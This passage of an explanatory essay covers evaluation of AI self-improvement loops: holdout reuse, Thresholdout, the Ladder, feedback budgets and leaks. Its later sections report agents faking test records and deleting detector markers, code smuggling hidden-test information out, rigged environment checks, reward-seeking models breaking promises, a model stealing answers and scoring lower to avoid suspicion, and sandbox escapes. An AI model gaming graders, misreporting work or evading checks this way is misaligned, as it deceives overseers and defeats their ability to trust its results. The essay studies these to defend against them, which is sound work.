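Suppose a prompt passes 66% of the shop's visible requests and 64% of the hidden ones. Thresholdout returns the visible score, 66%, so the only new information is that the two scores are close. For the prompt with the kettle instruction, which passed 78% of the visible requests and 65% of the hidden ones, Thresholdout might return 65.8% and reduce the budget.

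In the simulated analysis, Thresholdout removed essentially all of the overfitting. Its reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points, which was the threshold. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes slightly predictive, the analyst still found a good classifier. These runs used less noise than the proof requires.

The proven guarantee requires too many hidden cases for most loops. To answer 100 questions to within 10 points with 95% confidence, when up to 10 of them may reveal overfitting, the theorem requires about 14 million hidden cases. Using a fresh set of about 415 cases for each question would take 41,500 in total. By this calculation, the theorem requires fewer cases than fresh sets only after about 30,000 questions. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the theorem's settings for direct use.

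Thresholdout also suits a proposer that rarely overfits, because each large gap between visible and hidden scores uses up some of the budget. In the AgentSWE experiments, gains on visible tasks exceeded gains on hidden ones by 11 points on average, so with a 4-point threshold the budget could run out within a few rounds.

### Reporting only success or failure

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, propose revealing even less. The analyst submits a hypothesis and learns only whether it passed on the hidden data. The analyst can then use a fixed number of cases to reject a very large number of false hypotheses, provided they stop after a few hypotheses have passed.

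Rejections do little to weaken the hidden cases as a check, because the proposer could have simulated them. Suppose it writes a prompt, treats it as rejected, writes another, and continues until it has 100. It has done this without using the hidden cases, so the guarantee for candidates frozen in advance applies. The proposer would write the same 100 prompts if the real gate rejected the first 99. Only an acceptance could lead it to write prompts that are not on this list.

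Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* applies similar reasoning to leaderboards. If a new score beats the best so far by a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score in rounded form. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score. For k submissions and n cases, the error of the published best score is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote attack makes the error grow with √(k/n).

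A second version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the paired difference between the two submissions. The shop's edit would pass because its gain of 4 points exceeds its standard error of 2.4. A useless edit would pass about 15% of the time, so this test is much looser than PACE. The Ladder is meant to keep the published score accurate. Blum and Hardt describe the automatic margin as a rule of thumb without a formal guarantee.

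The Ladder nevertheless held up against the majority-vote attack, even when the attack used only the submissions that had improved the best score. Each improvement makes the next one harder to get by luck, so the number of lucky improvements grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. A real Kaggle contest on judging photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, was also rescored using the Ladder. A few places in the top ten changed, but the differences between those submissions were not statistically significant.

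The Ladder has known weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw that allows severe overfitting when the leaderboard has few cases. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives that when one participant has many accounts, the number of hidden cases required grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A loop with eight parallel workers has the same problem if each worker has its own Ladder and they share what they learn. Measuring all workers against one shared best score avoids it.

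### Setting a budget in advance

The value of short answers can be worked out by counting. If a proposer's next step depends only on the feedback so far, it can reach no more candidates than there are possible sequences of feedback. With N such sequences, the guarantee for frozen finalists gives a margin of

√(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)).

Bertran and colleagues apply this argument to a gate that reports only whether a candidate beat the best so far. Before the search starts, they set a limit of 50 tests and 7 improvements. The first candidate always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. The six later improvements can fall among the remaining 49 tests in about 14 million ways. With 5,000 cases and 95% confidence for all the improvements together, the margin only about doubles, from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh, because it depends on the logarithm of the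 number of possibilities.

The next table extends the calculation to other kinds of feedback and to a gate set as small as the shop's. Each margin applies to the version the loop keeps after 50 tests.

| What the proposer learns after each test | 5,000 cases | 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 2.8 points | 19 points |
| Whether it improved, with at most 7 improvements | 4.7 points | 33 points |
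| Whether it improved, with no limit | 6.1 points | 43 points |
| The exact score | 20.5 points | no useful limit |

These limits are for the worst case, and usual results are much better. For example, the majority-vote attack would gain only about 3 points from 50 exact scores on 5,000 cases. But even the strictest feedback leaves a margin too wide to be useful when there are only 100 cases.

The engineers have to choose the budgets before they see any results. If they run the loop, count four improvements and then calculate the margin for a budget of four, the guarantee no longer holds, because they would have picked a different budget after a different run. The system of Renggli and colleagues enforces this by requiring engineers to specify the number of tests at the start.

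### Replacing used cases

Once the engineers have used up the allowed number of tests on the hidden cases, they need new ones. They can show the old cases to the proposer, which can still use them to find faults. They also have to run the incumbent on the new set, since its old score came from different customers and was probably too high.

*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) describes a way to develop an agent from a written specification of its tools and policies. One coding agent turns the specification into tests, and a second revises the agent's prompt until it passes the visible tests, which make up 40% to 70% of the total. The hidden tests are kept in separate storage that the second coding agent cannot open.

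TDAD uses hidden tests differently in its benchmark experiments and in production. In the experiments, the tests stay fixed and hidden throughout a trial. In production, any hidden test that the finished agent fails becomes visible, and the coding agent revises the prompt again. This is sensible because a company wants to repair the faults it knows about, but the test can no longer serve as a held-out check. If the agent passes it next time, the company learns that this fault is gone, but not whether the agent handles similar cases. The company can still use the test to catch the fault if it returns.

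Moving only the failures also distorts the hidden tests that remain. Suppose an agent passes 31 of 40 hidden tests, and the engineers make the 9 failures visible. If the unchanged agent behaved as before, it would pass all 31 remaining tests, and its hidden pass rate would rise from 78% to 100%. The engineers would need newly written tests, or a fresh random sample, to measure progress.

Rehan's experiments suggest that such a measurement is worth having. On the first versions of four specifications, 11 of 12 attempts produced a prompt that passed the visible tests, and these prompts passed 97% of the hidden tests on average. After Rehan changed the requirements, only 7 of 12 attempts succeeded, averaging 78% on the hidden tests, with a low of 51%. The hidden tests contained more rewordings and borderline cases than the visible ones, so the gap between visible and hidden results also reflects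 the hidden tests' difficulty.

TDAD can write new tests at a total cost of about $2 to $3 for each version of a specification. But the same model writes both the tests and the prompt, so the tests may miss the same problems. Next month's customers are a better source of new tests for the shop.

### Why years of reuse did little harm

Machine learning researchers reused public test sets for years, and theory suggests their results should have become badly inflated. Dwork and colleagues noted in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that final scores on Kaggle often revealed significant overfitting to the public leaderboard. For example, almost 2,000 participants entered a contest to find signs of the Higgs boson in physics data. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team that led the public leaderboard had tuned its settings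 semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it fell to eighth place in the final ranking.

Larger studies found that this was unusual. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for the image-recognition benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

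A drop like this may occur because the models have become fitted to the old test set, because the new images are harder, or by chance in which images were sampled. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance accounts for about one point at most. To distinguish between the other two explanations, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test set, the newest models should have gained the most from it and dropped the most on the new images.

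More accurate models lost less accuracy on the new test sets. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older type of model fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues also recovered nearly the original ImageNet accuracies by selecting the easiest new images, which supports the explanation that the new images were harder.

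This is strong evidence that the progress was real, but it does not rule out slight overfitting. Harder images alone would make weak models lose more points than strong ones, which could hide a small inflation in the newer models' scores.

Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison because it splits one pool of test cases at random. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and final scores in 120 competitions, looking most closely at 34 that used plain accuracy and had at least 1,000 submissions each. In all but one of the 34, the two scores rose together along nearly the same line, and the exception had a faulty split. Overfitting was somewhat more common among the top tenth of submissions, but the gap between the two scores was usually less than one percentage point.

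Two other competitions showed large differences among their top submissions. One had a public test set of only 90 cases, and the other had about 4,000 test cases taken from recordings of just seven people. By contrast, the public test sets of the four busiest accuracy competitions ranged from about 3,000 to more than 500,000 cases. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally move together, although both can vary considerably. The mild results are therefore weak evidence about a loop that tests its prompts on 100 requests.

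### Research agents on eight datasets

Evidence from people may not apply to AI agents, which can run hundreds of experiments without getting tired. Bertran and colleagues tested agents built on Claude Opus on eight tasks: predicting income from census data, classifying artificial gene data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising images in two datasets, generating images, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and modelling text. They measured real performance on data that the agents could neither see nor query.

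When the agents received exact scores, their validation results stayed close to those on the untouched data for all eight tasks, even after up to several hundred attempts. Bertran and colleagues then replaced the score with a single bit that showed whether the model had beaten the best so far. Across three runs per task, the agents did as well as before or slightly better on all eight. The researchers suggest that agents mostly choose between strategies that differ greatly in quality, so the exact score adds little.

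One-bit feedback is attractive to developers because it greatly strengthens the guarantee and had no measurable downside in these experiments. On the five classification tasks, a sharper version of the bound gave margins between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The actual differences between scores on validation and untouched data were at most 1.9 points, and all fell within the margins.

A second experiment tested whether the agents' successful strategies were simple. Another agent read the full record of a search and described the winning strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens. A fresh agent then tried to build an equally good model from the description and the training data, without access to the validation data. One description for the film reviews named little more than a small language model to start from, a learning rate and a batch size.

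With either length, the fresh agents matched the original results at 38 of the 41 points where the search had found an improvement. Fresh agents given an empty description did only about as well as the original search's first attempt, so the descriptions contained real information. On the text-modelling task, 16 tokens were enough, but performance fell sharply at 8, when details such as the batch size no longer fit.

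A strategy that fits into 32 tokens has no room for the answers to thousands of validation cases, so large-scale memorisation is unlikely to explain the agents' success. The test was fairly lenient, though, because a fresh model counted as a match if the original was no more than 5% better in relative terms. For an original accuracy of 94%, a fresh model with 89.5% would pass. The formal guarantee is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation cases, a 32-token description gives a margin of about 20 percentage points, because the bound has to allow for every possible string of tokens, including nonsense.

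The result was different in the stress test, where agents could see the validation examples and were told to maximise their score. They overfitted at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Fresh agents failed to reproduce the gains at every one of those 38 checkpoints, even with 128 tokens, and their scores tracked the lower results on the untouched data instead. They also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, so a failed reproduction could be a warning of overfitting. It would probably miss milder cases, since the test defined overfitting as a gap of more than 10%.

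The stress test changed several conditions at once, so it cannot show how much the aggressive instructions mattered. For CIFAR-10, the researchers also cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and gave 10% of the images wrong labels. On three other tasks, they changed only the instructions and the agents' access to the validation examples. The agents overfitted by training on those examples, so access was clearly necessary.

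### What a strong optimiser could defeat

Bertran and colleagues review several proposed reasons why ordinary reuse does so little damage. Horia Mania and colleagues argued in 2019 that competing models make very similar predictions. If a hundred models agree on nearly every case, there are few independent chances for one to score well by luck. A strong optimiser could remove this protection by deliberately making its candidates different, as the majority-vote attack does with coin tosses.

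Also in 2019, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues showed that overfitting through scores is harder when each question has many possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a random guess is almost always wrong and its score gives little information. This slows an attack but doesn't stop it, and a capable model could narrow each image down to two plausible categories and guess between those, which would bring the problem close to the yes-or-no version.

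Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt suggested that analysts are limited in how they use past results, for instance by giving more weight to recent ones. This limit helps protect against the majority-vote attack, which requires the scores of all earlier submissions. A program that keeps a complete log has those scores, so the protection depends on how the loop's designers handle its memory.

Blum and Hardt's related explanation is that researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect following the Ladder, even if the leaderboard publishes every score. Nothing makes an optimiser limit itself in this way when it receives exact scores.

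Agents' successful strategies are likewise usually simple, but that can change with the agents' incentives. In the stress test, the agents abandoned simple strategies as soon as they had the data and instructions to do so. A harness can hold thousands of lines of code, which leaves plenty of room for special cases.

The limit on feedback, by contrast, does not depend on the optimiser's habits or skill. 50 yes-or-no answers with at most 7 improvements can lead a proposer to only a limited number of candidates, and the 4.7-point margin for 5,000 cases allows for the one whose score on those cases most overstates its true performance. The guarantee requires that the proposer has no other source of information about the hidden cases, such as having seen them in its original training. With 100 cases the margin is 33 points, so a developer who expects a strong optimiser to exploit the gate needs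 more cases or needs to replace them often.

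## When the proposer can reach the evaluator by another route

Every guarantee for hidden cases assumes that the proposer learns about them only through the channel being counted. For example, the 4.7-point margin for 50 tests on 5,000 cases accounts only for the gate's yes-or-no answers.

Even a small leak can matter. Suppose b bits of information about the hidden cases reach the proposer in addition to the gate's answers. Any of the N possible sequences of answers can then come with any of 2^b messages, so the proposer can reach up to N·2^b candidates. In the formula for the margin, ln(2N/δ) becomes

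ln(2N/δ) + b·ln 2.

A leak of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of ordinary text, raises the margin from 4.7 points to 9.6. A page of 1,000 characters raises it to about 75 points, which is too large to be a useful limit. Most leaks do far less harm than this worst case, but the engineers can't calculate a margin for a leak they don't know about.

The uncounted routes differ in what gets through:

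- *The hidden cases.* The model may have read them in its original training, or it may find them on the web, in a project's history or in files the evaluator left behind.
- *Control over the score.* The proposer may be able to change the tests, the logs or the program that computes the result.
- *The developers' knowledge.* People may read the hidden results and adjust the system accordingly.
- *The grader's habits.* The proposer may know what the grader tends to approve, for example because it wrote the tests itself or because a similar model does the judging.

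### Cases the model has already read

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bugs in 12 open-source projects. The model is given the code and a description of the bug, but not the tests. But the projects and the original fixes are public, so they can end up in a model's training data.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting whose name the task description did not give. The model's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which later version of the software had introduced it.

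OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The published account gives examples but no overall rate.

Faulty tests make this kind of memory more useful. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Many of the tests required details that the task description left out, so they rejected correct solutions. A model that remembers the original fix can pass such a test even when a correct solution based on the description might fail.

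The effect of memory was less clear in a newer benchmark. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) took 280 chains of 20 successive programming requests from the histories of 140 open-source projects. To test for memorisation, they showed models the first 40% of a passage from the developers' changes and asked them to continue it. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 19.2% of the passages almost word for word, and the GPT models reproduced less than 2%.

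But Opus 5.5's completion rate was 4.6 points lower on chains from projects it had memorised, with a 95% interval from 17.6 points lower to 7.9 points higher, so a moderate benefit from memorisation is still possible. One reason this differs from OpenAI's finding may be that BOBA's written requests name the functions the tests will call, so remembering those names gives a model no advantage.

A model with internet access doesn't need to remember anything, as the AIRA2 agent that downloaded a dataset with its test answers showed.

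### What the evaluator leaves behind

The evaluator itself can put hidden material where the proposer will find it. BOBA provides a rare measurement of how much this helps.

Cuadron and Gupta wanted to know whether agents build as well on their own code as on human developers' code when both have passed the hidden tests. In the first version of the experiment, the evaluator copied the hidden tests into the agent's working environment, ran them and saved the result. The tests for earlier requests were therefore still there when the next request arrived. They covered only older behaviour that had to keep working, not the new feature.

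In a second version, the agents never received these tests. At the same points in the same projects, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 completed 4 to 5 percentage points more of the next requests when they could see the old tests. The tests showed agents when they had broken something, and revealed names and conventions that the next hidden tests relied on. Two other models also ran both versions, but technical differences between their runs make it impossible to determine how much the leak affected them.

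The fix was to save the agent's work before any hidden material entered the environment, make a copy, and run the tests on the copy. The evaluator then discarded the copy, and the agent continued in an environment that had never contained the tests.

The leak barely affected the comparison the experiment was meant to make, because it helped agents equally whether they were building on their own code or the developers'. A similar leak might matter more in a self-improvement loop. If the evaluator left more tests behind in every round, a candidate in round 30 would have more of them to use than the incumbent had in round 5, so its score could be higher even if the harness hadn't improved. Rerunning the incumbent under the same conditions would make the comparison fair, but both scores would still be too high.

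A throwaway copy also doesn't stop a submitted program from carrying information out of the test environment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. To prevent this, an evaluator has to restrict what the test run returns as well as what goes into it.

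### Control over the score

A proposer that can change how its work is scored can raise its score without any information about the hidden cases. The Darwin Gödel Machine, developed by Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia, rewrites the code of its own programming agent. Its developers found that the agent sometimes wrote false records of running tests. In one case, the record listed six passed tests, none of which the agent had run. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the agent later read such records as evidence that its changes worked.

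*Darwin Godel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to have the system fix its tendency to invent records of tool use. The developers scored each new version on three programming tasks, with a maximum score of 2.0. To detect invented records, they had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was imitating a tool rather than using one.

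One version scored 1.67 with a partial but genuine solution. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped writing the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent test results, but the detector no longer had anything to find. Selecting the highest score would have meant keeping this version over the one that had reduced the problem.

The developers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, which made this kind of cheating less frequent, but the agent could still edit the log that the detector depended on. All the agents also ran in isolated environments, which protected the host computer but not a score calculated from files inside the environment.

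Cuadron and Gupta ran into the same problem while building BOBA. Each project needed a software environment in which the developers' own changes passed the tests. When they didn't pass, GPT-5.6 proposed a repair to the environment, and an automatic check decided whether to accept it. An audit found that some repairs had manipulated the check, for example by reporting a passed test as failed where the check expected a failure. The researchers dropped 32 environments and traced the problem to having run the check inside the environment it was supposed to certify.

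### When developers carry the information

Developers can pass on hidden information without noticing. Suppose the appliance shop's engineers read the failures in the gate set and see that many concern gifts returned without a receipt. They tell the proposer to pay more attention to gifts. The proposer still hasn't read a hidden request, but its next prompt depends on what those requests contain. Information from the final test leaks in the same way if the engineers restart the loop with different settings because the result disappointed them.

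*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents a larger version of this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes on their answers. A few companies could test several variants of a model in private and withdraw scores they didn't want to publish. The paper identifies 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

A company that tests 27 variants and publishes only the best is using the public leaderboard as a gate set. If all 27 were equally good, the winner's score would be about 2 standard errors too high on average, and the public would not know that the other 26 had been tested.

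Companies can also learn from the data the site collects. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even limited extra Arena data can improve a model's result by up to 112% in relative terms on a test set drawn from the same kind of data. It interprets this as fitting to the Arena rather than better general quality. Some of this may help people who ask similar questions, but a test set from the same source can't show whether the improvement carries over to other uses.

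### Tests that share the proposer's assumptions

If the proposer writes the hidden tests, a wrong program can pass them even if the proposer couldn't see them while writing it, because the tests and the program may rest on the same misunderstanding. Cuadron and Gupta had models write tests from a written request alone, then ran the tests on the original developers' correct code and on wrong code for the same request.

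Claude Fable 5's tests accepted the correct code only 56% of the time and rejected only 13% of the wrong code. The 13% figure comes from only seven projects and is very uncertain. The tests of another model, GLM-5.2, rejected 84% of the wrong code, but they accepted the correct code only 42% of the time. Hiding tests like these from the proposer would not make them a good measure of whether a program is correct.

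A judge from the same model family can also share the proposer's errors. In both cases, engineers can reduce the problem by changing the test writer or the judge. The problem is harder to reduce if the proposer has learned what graders in general reward.

### A proposer that needs no leak

Suppose a model has learned in training that graders prefer a completed task to an honest report of failure. When it rewrites the shop's prompt, it tells the support agent to report every request as resolved. If the evaluator rewards such reports, scores rise equally on visible and hidden requests, so the gap between them doesn't reveal the problem.

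Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this tendency *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it believes a grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, the model is hard to detect because it behaves just like one that follows the developers' wishes. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

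They trained two copies of each model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a compact way of building lists in code and users who prefer a longer way. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If R is the rate at which a copy uses the compact style, the measure of reward-seeking is

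R(grader prefers compact, users prefer long) − R(grader prefers long, users prefer compact).

The difference is positive for a model that follows the grader and negative for one that follows the users. The documents had to describe a conflict between the two, because if they had mentioned only the grader, a model might have adopted the compact style on the assumption that users would like it too. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in a prompt, because models can disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test.

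They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one run of reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that a grader scores highly. The run was meant to increase capability and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks and three style choices, later versions followed the grader more. Conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed the models' behaviour much less. The increase in following the grader was clear on two of the four main task sets and mixed on the other two.

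Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
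|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could look very honest or very dishonest depending on what it believed about the grader. An honest result on one test would therefore be little evidence of how it would behave with a different grader or with none. The researchers found the same pattern in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify a report.

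### How far the measurement can be trusted

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models whose preferences they knew, having trained one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but on three of four task sets the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one style choice, this training raised the average difference in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

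The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family. The tasks were mostly short, and models didn't always recall the invented documents while working. A result of zero could therefore mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't change its beliefs. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. More capable models might recognise an implanted belief and hide their real preferences.

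The study also did not test a self-improvement loop. It shows that some models adapt their own behaviour to a grader, so they would plausibly adapt the changes they propose to a grader too. How often this happens in a working loop is unknown.

### What the defences leave open

Isolation is the most direct defence against leaked tests and altered scores. In the final version of BOBA, the agent and the grader run in separate environments, and only the project's saved history passes between them. The grader starts from a fresh copy, runs the agent's program without permission to read or change the tests, and records the results where the program can't reach them. Cuadron and Gupta tested this setup with 20 known ways of defeating a grader, which all scored zero, and five unusual but legitimate submissions, which all passed.

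Isolation can't remove what a model learned in training. It also can't stop a program from recognising particular inputs and treating them specially, which the researchers acknowledge as a limit of any test that runs code. Isolation can also fail, and Scientific American describes several AI tests that reached the internet. OpenAI's agents escaped their environment, while earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta had been connected by accident. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored".

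Cases written after the model's training ended protect against memorization, but they are scarce in public sources. Only one of BOBA's 4,404 distinct requests is newer than the earliest known training cutoff among the models it compared. OpenAI recommends paying experts to write tests in private, which is expensive. Fresh cases can also lose this protection when a developer replaces the proposer with a newer model that has a later cutoff. Fresh cases don't help against reward-seeking if the same grader scores them.

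A grader of a different kind can help with that, but a model from another company may not be different enough. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review correct and incorrect programs written by the same ten models. Seven reviewers accepted at least 77% of the incorrect programs, and the other three rejected at least 41% of the correct ones. None could reliably tell the two apart, even though they could run the code and write their own tests.

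Tests written independently of the proposer use a different kind of evidence, but they also need checking. OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Besides relying on the employee's checks, the shop could record whether customers had to write again about the same problem.

Audits of accepted changes can find problems that don't show up in the score. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers discovered the missing markers because the system kept a record of every change. Audits work best when changes are small enough to read, and *Darwin Godel Machine* warns that repeated self-modification could make an agent's code too complex for people to understand.

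Auditors who read a model's reasoning instead of its code can miss actions aimed at the grader. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. At least 7% of the transcripts therefore contained such an action without discussion of the grader. Auditors can't rely on suspiciously high scores to reveal cheating either. The same paper describes a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the right answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

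Outside evaluators have less reason to overlook such problems, and they can keep their cases and grading programs away from the developer. But the proposer may still attack their tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation. Developers can also use an outside evaluation to choose among versions, by submitting many and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena was independent of Meta but gave it 27 private results to choose from. An outside evaluator can limit this by setting the number of tests in advance and publishing every result, even those the developer wants to withdraw.
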